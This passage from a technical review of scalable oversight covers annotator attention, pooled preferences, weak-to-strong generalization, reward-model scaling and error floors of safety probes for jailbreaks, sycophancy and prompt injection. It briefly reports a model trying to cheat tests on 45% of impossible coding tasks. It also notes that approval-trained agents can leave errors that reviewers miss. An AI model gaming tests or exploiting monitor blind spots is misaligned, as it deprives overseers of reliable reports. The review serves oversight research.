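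*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, proposes to put that information into the model by adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula for how well each annotator's feedback is likely to match their real preferences. In a test with unreliable annotators, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than models built with existing methods did. This approach assumes that the developer can estimate how reliable annotators are, and Xing's result implies that the estimate has to draw on something other than their choices.

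Low attention also makes labels less informative. Suppose a developer knows that there is no default, knows β, and only wants to know whether the true gap is +δ or −δ. Xing proves that to be wrong with probability at most α, any method needs at least

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

labels. For a gap of 1 and a 5% risk of error, that is 324 labels at β = 0.1 and 1,296 at β = 0.05. A simple majority vote needs about 1,080 and 4,330. Halving attention therefore quadruples the cost. At zero attention the labels are coin flips, so no number of them is enough.

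This bound alone does not imply a lasting limit. If labellers have no default and pay any attention, the majority is right. Low attention then has the same effect as random labelling errors at a rate close to one half. Lasting errors come from defaults that outweigh the attended gap, from fitting a single score when attention is uneven, and from differences that nobody notices.

### Raising attention

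The obvious remedy is to help annotators notice more. The information in a label grows as the square of the annotator's attention, β, so a label given ten times the attention carries about as much information as a hundred ordinary ones. If β grows faster than the square root of the time spent, fewer, slower judgements give more information per hour than many quick ones. Raising attention can also remove a lasting error, as in the polish example, where the majority becomes right once β exceeds 0.5.

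Developers could give annotators more time, tools for checking facts, or critiques written by another AI system. More time helps only if the annotator could find the flaw unaided. Critiques help if they mostly point to real flaws and the annotator can verify them. But annotators could accept a persuasive but mistaken critique by default, and annotators who all see critiques from the same model would share its mistakes.

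### How large the misfit is in practice

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. The dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models.

Single scores left 4.2% of the variation in log odds unexplained, measured as a share of the weighted sum of squares. Some of this is sampling noise, so Xing generated 2,000 artificial datasets from the fitted Bradley-Terry model. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in these datasets and exceeded 3.5% in one of every twenty. The probability of a share of 4.2% or more was 0.8%.

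The cycles are probably real but small. The best single-score fit lost 0.0034 bits per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after correcting for noise. For an evenly matched pair of models, a loss of 0.0013 bits means the predicted win rate is off by about 2 percentage points, compared with 13 points for every prediction in the example of A, B and C.

Uneven attention is only one possible cause of these cycles, since pooling votes from many users and prompts can also create them. The evidence also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). But the small misfit is only limited reassurance, because the test can't detect a general preference for long or confident answers. It also compares whole models, which averages over the individual responses where a hidden flaw would matter.

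To look at attention directly, Xing used an existing experiment in which the right answers were known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of the true gap on the log odds (β) ranged from 0.45 in the least sensitive participant to 2.70 in the most sensitive. By the 1/β² rule, the least sensitive participant would need about 36 times as many labels as the most sensitive to provide the same information about a small gap.

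A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was, while response time carried 0.035 bits about how much better. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, though people may also look longer at an option they already favour.

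Xing recommends recording response times to help distinguish near-ties from large gaps that annotators failed to detect. The bar task only partly supports this, because both bars were in plain view. An annotator who never suspects that a citation is fabricated may answer quickly, which would make the comparison look easy.

### Pooling people who want different things

Cycles and misleading scores can also arise when every annotator is attentive and accurate. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", their term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed.

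In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns from its users' feedback whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. To put numbers on it, suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning it is then worth an average of 1.2 units per user. But comparisons record only which option each user prefers, not how much it matters to them, so 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grant out and the reward model learns to do so.

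Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average share of wins. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, and it is why B ranks above A in Xing's example. Annotators can sometimes gain influence under this rule by misreporting their preferences.

Pooling does not harm the ranking if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response. But in general, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value, even from unlimited comparisons. The learned ranking can be wrong even if most feedback favours the more valuable response in every pair.

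The researchers tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which mixes comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often the models' rankings matched annotators' judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

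| Reward model | Training comparisons | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. The cautious version ranks responses by a score near the bottom of that range, which the response should exceed 99% of the time. If scores follow a normal distribution, a response with an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 would get about −2.7. One with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would get about 0.5 and rank higher.

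This remedy works only if the disagreement shows up in the data. Helpful but harmful answers get a wide range of scores because only one of the two groups of comparisons favours them. If every annotator missed the harm, the range would be narrow and the cautious ranking would make little difference.

If people disagree because they want different things, their disagreement isn't labelling error, and error rates estimated from agreement will be too high. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) makes the related claim that much disagreement disappears once the question is specific. Five annotators judged 500 model outputs. They agreed 63% of the time on whether an output was good medical advice, 85% on whether it recommended only approved drugs and flagged contraindications, and 99% when they ran a written policy as code and reported the result.

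These figures come from a single-author company paper promoting the company's own method. Near-perfect agreement is also unsurprising when a program supplies the verdict. A specific question ties the answer to a standard the developer chose, so if the list of approved drugs is wrong, annotators will agree on wrong labels.

### When approval does not show correctness

Some judgements remain hard even when the question is clear and the expert is attentive. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) apply this to plans for using AI agents to do safety research. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a set of experiments shows about whether the next AI system is safe. They argue that human approval doesn't indicate correctness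 on such tasks, so training on more of it won't reliably make the agents correct.

Training on approval may also change which errors remain. Suppose that out of 100 research reports, 10 contain an obvious error and another 10 a subtle one, and that reviewers catch nine of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones. They approve the other 90 reports. If training on their verdicts eliminates the obvious errors, they will approve 99 reports, of which nine are still wrong. The research has improved, but reviewers now catch only one in ten flawed reports, down from half.

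Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research also contains systematic errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In most fields, later results expose earlier mistakes. The researchers think there may be no chance to correct mistakes this way in safety research, because the first clear sign of one could be the deployment of a dangerous system.

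Their case rests mainly on argument, and the evidence they cite from current systems supports only part of it. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, which fits their claim that misbehaviour gets worse on harder tasks. But they also say many current errors are relatively easy to catch, so such figures don't show that reviewers are being fooled.

One response to the problem is to split a hard judgement into easier ones. In AI debate, for instance, two systems argue and a person needs to settle only one crucial step. This approach requires smaller questions that are easier to judge and a sound way to combine the answers, which is difficult when the answers rest on a shared assumption. If ten studies each seem to show that a system is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how it works, all ten could be wrong together.

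### Whether an overseer can surpass its annotators

A more optimistic reply is that a capable model may learn what its annotators meant and ignore their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small language model in the role of the human annotator. They trained the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure is the share of the accuracy gap that the student recovers:

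(student − weak supervisor) / (same large model with correct labels − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Models trained on a weaker model's labels nearly always outperformed the weaker model. On 22 standard language tasks, a GPT-4-family model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. On reward modelling, the task closest to oversight, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

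Despite these gains, training on more weak labels can make the student less accurate. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. In their reward-modelling experiments with large differences in size, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen every example once, so even labels that were new to it made it worse. Stopping training at the best moment, which requires correct labels, would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap.

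More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. The researchers also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. On the language tasks with the weakest supervisor, this raised the share of the gap that the largest student recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method assumes that the student already represents the right answer and tends to favour it.

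Burns and colleagues mention two ways their setup may be too easy. A future model will probably represent human judgement well, which would make human mistakes easier to imitate than those of a small language model. The students were also trained on a great deal of human text, which may have included correct answers to tasks like those in the tests. A model that surpasses people may have no such examples to learn from.

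Theoretical work helps explain when students do better than their teachers. One result, discussed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), is that

student error ≤ teacher error − (misfit − ε),

where misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels and ε is a residual. A student gains by failing to reproduce the labels, provided that the correct rule is among those it can learn. A student that reproduces every label has no misfit and no guaranteed gain. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) observes that explanations usually assume the student has more capacity than the teacher, stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated rules), or an early end to training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise warns against training the student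 too long on weak labels.

Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that when a student finds the closest fit within a fixed linear class under squared error, its error equals the best it could achieve with correct labels plus the part of the labellers' error that it can represent. In one of their examples, two sets of labellers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. A language model can easily represent a pattern such as "confident answers are better", so labellers' mistakes that follow such a pattern are the most likely to be passed on.

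A developer can't tell which case applies by only collecting more unlabelled examples and having the same labellers judge them. Li and Cai construct two situations in which this information is identical, but a student trained on a given labeller's labels is better than that labeller in one and worse in the other. The developer needs some correct labels to tell the situations apart. The number depends on how many labellers the developer has to choose between and how they differ, not on the size of the student's representation.

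A later experiment shows how much correct labels can help. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a weak teacher's activations whether each of the teacher's answers was correct. They then trained the student only on the answers predicted most likely to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, a teacher that was 53% accurate supervised a student with 14 billion parameters.

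| Training of the 14-billion-parameter student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.4% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% |
| Filtered weak labels | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 87.0% |

Across eight teacher-student pairs on these questions, filtered labels were significantly better than correct ones in one case, statistically indistinguishable in five and worse in two. But the filter had to learn from correct labels on a related dataset, and it became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used tasks with answers that can be checked. To build a similar filter for subtle safety failures, a developer would need related cases where the right verdict is already known.

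## Do reward models stop improving as preference data grows?

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response marked as better. If accuracy stops rising with more training comparisons, the test labels may be noisy, the model too small, the training data too narrow or the test too easy. An experiment can tell these causes apart only if it varies the relevant factor, such as model size or the noise in the test labels.

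Random noise in the test labels shrinks measured gains but doesn't eliminate them. At 25% noise, measured accuracy rises half as much as true accuracy. Noise also limits how high any model can score, so if another model does much better on the same test, noise didn't cause the plateau. If a larger model does better with the same comparisons, size was a limit. If the same number of different comparisons gives better results, the data were too narrow. If a test is too easy, scores bunch near 100%, while a harder test still separates the models.

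### The first curves

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each doubling of the data raised the models' accuracy at predicting which summary a labeller had preferred by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 therefore raised accuracy about as much as making the model four times larger.

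Trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single human, but it may still have had room to improve. On summaries of news articles, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Given that rate of agreement between labellers, a perfect model would agree with them about 67% of the time if their errors fall mostly on hard pairs, and up to 79% of the time if their errors are spread evenly across all pairs.

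Bai and colleagues trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For their helpfulness comparisons, where the correct response is the one a crowdworker chose, they fitted

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. The natural logarithm is the usual convention, and it gives 1.04 points per doubling of the data, very close to the figure from Stiennon and colleagues. Base 10 would give only 0.45 points. The table applies both readings to a model with 100 billion parameters.

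| Comparisons | Accuracy, natural logarithm | Accuracy, base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 160,000 | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| 800,000 | 75.5% | 73.5% |
| 8 million | 78.9% | 75.0% |

On the more likely reading, ten times as much data raises accuracy by 3.5 points, which lowers the error from 28% to 24.5%, or by about an eighth. Only the first row assumes an amount of data close to what Bai and colleagues had.

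The fitted line must flatten eventually. Agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers implied a ceiling of about 75%, which the line would cross at about 590,000 comparisons. The test labels come from the same crowdworkers, so the agreement rate and the models' accuracy are comparable in principle. But agreement was measured on 320 pairs that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness. The reward models scored several points lower on these pairs than on the full test set, so Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was poor, and the real ceiling may well be higher.

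The formula didn't hold for other data. When Bai and colleagues trained on the Reddit summaries, accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. They suggest this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries. On their own mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, the trend was still roughly logarithmic but less regular.

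A changing test set can also hide progress. Bai and colleagues found that reward models are less accurate on pairs in which both responses score highly. Such pairs are closer in quality, rarer in the training data and perhaps harder to judge. A developer who keeps updating the test set with pairs from better assistants could therefore see flat accuracy while the reward model improves.

Accuracy can also seem to plateau when the amount of data increases only slightly. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 125 million parameters averaged 60.4% accuracy against human labels with 10% of the training data, 65.6% with 40% and 64.9% with 50%. The paper describes this as diminishing returns, but going from 40% to 50% is only a third of a doubling. The formula above predicts a gain of just 0.3 points for that increase, which random variation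 could easily have hidden.

### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used over 200 times as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues. They took pairs of answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and counted the answer with more net votes as the better one. They trained models of three sizes on about 15 million pairs, using each pair once, and tracked the logistic loss on tests from other sources.

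| Type of test | Correct response | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | the one without a planted flaw | loss falls | loss falls | loss falls |
| Objective | the one with a verified answer | no generalisation on any test | loss falls on some tests, rises on others | loss falls on all six tests |
| Subjective | the one that website users, trained annotators or GPT-4 preferred | flat or rising | flat or rising | flat or rising |

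Model size clearly limited performance on the objective tests. As training went on, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on a set of hard science questions, while the largest model, trained on the same pairs, improved.

The subjective curves are harder to explain. Accuracy on held-out forum votes kept rising, so learning hadn't stopped. Random noise in the test labels could hide part of a gain but wouldn't by itself turn it into a decline, whereas overconfidence could. Suppose a model ranks 65% of pairs correctly, with a gap of 1 between the two scores in every pair, so that its average loss is 0.66. If every gap grows to 2, the ranking stays the same but the loss rises to 0.83.

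Wang and colleagues suspected that differences in taste were responsible, so they tested for the effect of style. Early in training, their models were right on 82% of the forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the latter pairs then rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so the models were learning to rely less on length. This would look like a decline if the test annotators preferred long answers. The researchers therefore predicted the test labels from the reward gap together with differences in length and formatting. After they accounted for style, the largest model mostly beat the 7-billion-parameter one, but further training still brought no improvement.

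This procedure also rescales the reward scores, so overconfidence can't fully explain the flat curves. Style can't fully explain them either, because accounting for it made almost no difference on the test labelled by trained annotators. Forum voters and test annotators may differ in other ways, such as how much they value a thorough explanation, but the experiment can't confirm this because all the long training runs used votes from the same network of sites.

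Shorter runs did vary the source, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from one forum at a time. On RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, the model scored 84% when trained on StackExchange, 77% on Reddit and 69% on Quora. The 15-point difference between StackExchange and Quora is larger than the gain that the formula from Bai and colleagues gives for ten thousand times as many comparisons, although that formula describes a different test. Training only on StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83%, so narrow subject matter alone didn't do much harm.

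Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on three ordinary preference datasets. The table gives the models' accuracy, after accounting for style, with and without prior training on the forum votes.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Pairs | Chatbot Arena votes, without → with | Maths, without → with | Harmlessness, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 63.3% → 64.9% | 71.0% → 71.6% | 72.7% → 74.0% |
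| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 63.2% → 63.9% | 71.8% → 74.4% | 69.7% → 70.9% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 66.2% → 66.8% | 79.0% → 80.2% | 62.9% → 63.8% |

The largest dataset gave the best results on maths and the worst on harmlessness, and the 72-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. These rows show that a larger collection can make a reward model better overall but worse at the judgement that matters most for safety. They aren't a learning curve, because the three datasets differ in much more than size. GPT-4 also supplied most of the harmlessness labels, so part of the drop in harmlessness scores may be disagreement with GPT-4's standard. On RewardBench's safety section, the models without forum training scored 91% to 92% whichever dataset they used. Those with it scored between 89% and 95%, with no steady decline as the dataset grew.

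### Curation against scale

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, human annotators checked a core set of pairs. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples in their prompts. Each round focused on the kinds of pairs the current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the reward model screened the rest automatically. The pipeline kept pairs whose labels matched the model's prediction and sent the others back to the language models.

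The results can be compared with those of an earlier model that the same group trained on about 80,000 pairs, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes PPE as a benchmark with one part based on human votes and one on verifiable answers.

| Test | Correct response | About 80,000 pairs | 26 million curated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | labelled as better | 93.1% | 96.4% |
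| RewardBench 2 | best of four, in most cases | 71.8% | 84.1% |
| PPE Preference | preferred by Chatbot Arena users | 62.2% | 77.3% |
| PPE Correctness | verified as correct | 62.5% | 83.4% |

Reward models improved little on RewardBench (first row) but gained 12 to 21 points in the other rows, so the apparent plateau on RewardBench comes from an easy test. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90% on RewardBench did not consistently do better elsewhere than those scoring about 80%.

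The third row helps explain the flat curves in *WorldPM*. Its Arena test drew on the same benchmark, and its reward models reached only 63% to 69%. A score of 77% means that noise in the users' votes did not stop them from scoring higher, unless some of the public pairs used for training overlapped with the test.

The table alone can't show whether scale or curation produced the gains, because both changed. An experiment on an early version with 16 million pairs separates the two effects better. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced a model no better than the one trained on the initial seed data. When the added pairs were curated, accuracy rose as their number grew. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

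Human screening mattered most. In a test of the first round, adding pairs screened only by language models raised the average score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs screened by people raised it by 2.3 points. The researchers then varied the resources available to the human annotators.

| Help given to annotators | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (reward model before their labels) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
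| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, code execution and AI assistants | 74.2 |

This supports Xing's argument for getting annotators to pay more attention. Each condition used a different set of pairs, but models trained on those sets in a preliminary check differed by at most 0.6 points. The first gain could therefore be due to chance, but the last almost certainly isn't.

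The researchers also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some of the pairs that the pipeline had discarded, then added these pairs to the 26 million. The average score across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing labels should help only if most of them were wrong by the benchmarks' standards. Collecting more labels like these without reversing them would have made the reward model worse.

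Larger models still scored higher when trained on the same data. Reward models built from four sizes of the Qwen3 language model and trained on the same 26 million pairs scored 61% on RewardBench 2 with 0.6 billion parameters, 68% with 1.7 billion, 76% with 4 billion and 78% with 8 billion. By contrast, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that reward models that output only a score gain little from growing to 70 billion parameters, while those that write out their reasoning first improve substantially between 7 and 32 billion. It compares published models with different training data, so it is weaker evidence about size than the Qwen3 series.

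### Harder and less familiar tests

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 cases in six categories. Outside the ties category, each case has one good response and three bad ones, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), so guessing scores 25%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 26 million pairs scored 97% on safety but only 66% on judging whether a response follows precise instructions. With the reversed pairs added, the scores were 97% and 68%. Few errors remain on the safety cases, so progress there will look slow however the data changes. The test may not include subtle failures, so a high safety score is little evidence about them.

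*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models outside the usual subject matter, on 1,331 pairs of responses to legal tasks in Chinese. Legal annotators wrote scoring criteria from a reference answer. Rules or a language model then applied the criteria, and a person confirmed each result. The Llama model trained on 26 million pairs scored 71% and its predecessor 67%, whereas they were 12 points apart on RewardBench 2. Much of the gain from the extra data evidently didn't transfer, although the change of language may matter as much as the change of subject. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version scored 78%.

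General-purpose language models did better than most specialised reward models, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 87%. Two people who separately judged a sample of about 67 pairs agreed 84% of the time, excluding ties. That sample is small, and the benchmark includes only pairs on which a person and the automatic score agreed, so its labels should be more reliable than one person's. These figures therefore don't show that the model has surpassed human judgement or reached a ceiling.

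When Huang and colleagues gave the models the reference answer, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy rose to 92% and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's rose from 78% to 86%. Many of the original errors therefore came from missing legal knowledge rather than noisy test labels. Further training on legal preferences brought only small and inconsistent gains.

### A judge that levels off after 3,000 examples

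Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, split the task of comparing responses between two language models with 8 billion parameters each. The first reads a prompt and two responses and writes a short list of criteria, called a rubric. The second, the judge, uses the rubric to pick the better response. Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 85.6% with the rubric writer trained on 1,000 examples and 86.0% with it trained on 12,000. The judge improved between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, then stayed level up to 20,000.

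The benchmarks still had room for improvement. With the same 3,000 examples for each part, 14-billion-parameter models scored 88.3% and 8-billion-parameter models scored 87.0%, so size was one limit. The kind of training data mattered more. In the main method, a much larger teacher model analyses how the two responses differ, then writes the rubric that the smaller model learns to imitate. When the teacher wrote the rubric in one step, accuracy with an untrained judge fell from 85.8% to 79.0%. Better examples therefore raised accuracy by nearly 7 points, compared with 0.4 points for twelve times as many examples.

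The early plateau fits the idea that training mostly draws out abilities a model already has, since an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge scored 76.4% without a rubric. Filtering the examples may also have contributed. The researchers kept a rubric only if a language model using it reached the labelled verdict, which removes many of the pairs that are hard for the model. More examples selected this way would add little information about those pairs. The researchers didn't vary the filter or the teacher, so the experiment can't show whether a better teacher would raise the plateau.

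*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models that judge images and text. Accuracy levelled off under every change to training the researchers tried, and the way they generated flawed examples determined what the scores tracked. A model's rank on the benchmarks did not predict its rank at choosing the best of several responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) instead measures how much a policy gains as the number of comparisons increases from 600 to 300,000.

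### Labels from AI models

Many of the larger datasets use labels from language models, which are cheap and follow the same standard throughout. This consistency lets a reward model learn the labeller's standard quickly, but it also means the labeller repeats its mistakes on responses of the same kind.

In an invented example, a reward model trained on n clean labels has an error rate of 1,000/n. Human labels are wrong at random 25% of the time, which raises the error rate to about 4,000/n. AI labels cost a hundredth as much as human labels, but they are always wrong on the same 10% of cases, and the reward model learns these mistakes fully.

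| Budget, in human labels | Error with human labels | Error with AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 10.1% |
| 40,000 | 10% | 10.0% |
| 100,000 | 4% | 10.0% |
| 1 million | 0.4% | 10.0% |

AI labels are much better than human labels on the small budget but much worse on the large ones. In practice, human annotators share some mistakes too, so their error would also have a floor. A strong student may not copy all of a labeller's errors, though Burns and colleagues found that students usually recovered little of the gap in reward modelling.

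AI labels often disagree with human labels. In *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), a reward model's labels matched the majority choice of human judges in 71.4% of cases. Some of the remaining 28.6% will be close calls. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that the GPT-4 labels in UltraFeedback often conflict with a specialised reward model's scores, but this doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

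A labelling model's consistent errors are hardest to notice when an AI model also labels the test. If GPT-4 labels both the training data and the test, a reward model can score well by reproducing GPT-4's mistakes. More training data would then seem to help even if accuracy against human judgement had stopped rising. A test with verified answers avoids this problem, but it can only cover questions whose answers can be verified.

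Combining several AI labellers removes errors peculiar to one of them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues screened pairs this way using only language models, sampling each model several times and merging the verdicts, but this gained only 0.1 points. Adding similar human-labelled pairs to the prompts gained about 0.9 points more. A modest number of careful human labels can therefore make a much larger number of AI labels more useful, provided the human labels cover the cases the AI models get wrong.

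## Do safety monitors and probes reach an error floor?

A probe has few weights to train, so researchers can vary the number of labels, the size of the monitored model and the task in a single experiment. Wu and Wei varied all three, using six datasets of up to a million labels each and 20 language models from five families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on ten amounts of data, starting from 32 labels, and tested it on 36,000 held-out texts.

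The probes had to tell true statements from false ones, spot sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim), decide whether a text violates a given policy, and recognise harmful requests, whether the requests stood alone or appeared in jailbreak prompts or in data that an AI agent reads (prompt injection). Each dataset consists of pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label.

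Wu and Wei compared the last-token probe with an all-layer probe, which reads every layer at every token and scores a text by its highest smoothed token score. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the all-layer probe has 100,352 weights, 28 times as many as the last-token probe.

### What probe error measures

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rates a probe without fixing a cut-off for flagging texts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad text scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Wu and Wei define probe error as

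E = 1 − AUROC,

which is the share of bad–good pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order. Guessing gives 0.5.

A probe with a low error can still miss many bad texts. Suppose the scores of good and bad texts follow two normal curves of equal width and E is 0.05. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of good texts, the probe catches only half of the bad ones, and at 0.1% it catches about 22%. Wu and Wei also fitted their formulas to the miss rate at these two false-alarm rates, and the fit was about as close as for E.

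Many public safety datasets are too easy to show where learning stops. Wu and Wei checked 14, on which a simple classifier using only words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00. The all-layer probe had a median AUROC of 0.90 after just 32 labels.

### The two fitted laws

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error falls as a power of model size:

E(N) = A × N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. On truth judgement with the Qwen2.5 family, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216. The measured error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest, and each doubling in size multiplies the error by 0.86. At that rate, halving the error takes a model about 25 times larger.

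Wu and Wei treat E(N) as the floor for a model of size N. Their second law describes how error approaches it as the number of labels D grows:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N).

Error starts at 0.5 with no labels and falls halfway to its floor after B/√N labels, where N is the model's size, so larger models need fewer labels to reach that point. For the 7-billion-parameter model on truth judgement, B is 3,427 and the halfway point is about 1,240 labels. The law gives an error of 0.140 at 10,000 labels, 0.100 at 100,000 and 0.095 at a million. The increase from 10,000 to 100,000 labels therefore removes more than a quarter of the error, and the increase to a million removes about a twentieth of what remains.

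The constants differ a good deal between tasks. The last two columns apply the first law to two of the Qwen2.5 models.

| Task | A | α | B | Floor at 7 billion parameters | Floor at 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 112 | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | 1,326 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 111 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | 3,427 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
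| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | 2,388 | 0.093 | 0.064 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 2,135 | 0.113 | 0.071 |

They also differ between families. On truth judgement, doubling the model's size multiplies the floor by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 for Ministral-3.

When D is large, the error above the floor shrinks as 1/D under the second law, the same rate as the worst-case bound for the realizable setting. Wu and Wei also tried a version in which it shrinks as D^(−g), with g fitted to the data. For the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5, g ranged from 0.37 on prompt injection to 1.33 on sycophancy. Cutting the error above the floor tenfold therefore takes about 510 times as many labels for prompt injection and 6 times as many for sycophancy. For the last-token probe on truth judgement, g was 0.61, or about 44 times as many labels. The 1/√n rate implies a 100-fold increase, which is within the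 range of these results, although the theorems behind that rate concern wrong verdicts, not wrongly ordered pairs.

The floor is an estimate, because Wu and Wei fitted it to the error at a million labels. If error is still falling slowly at that point, the true floor is lower. On general harm, for example, the probe on the smallest model needed 3,200 labels to reach an error of 0.15 and 560,000 to reach 0.10. On truth judgement, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.15 with 16,000 labels but was still above 0.10 after a million.

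The size law predicts better than the label law. Wu and Wei fitted the laws to the smaller models in a family, then used them to predict the next model's error. The predictions were within 0.02 in 72% of cases at the largest number of labels, and in 47% of cases over whole learning curves. A miss of 0.02 is large when the error is 0.06.

### Is the floor in the labels or in the model?

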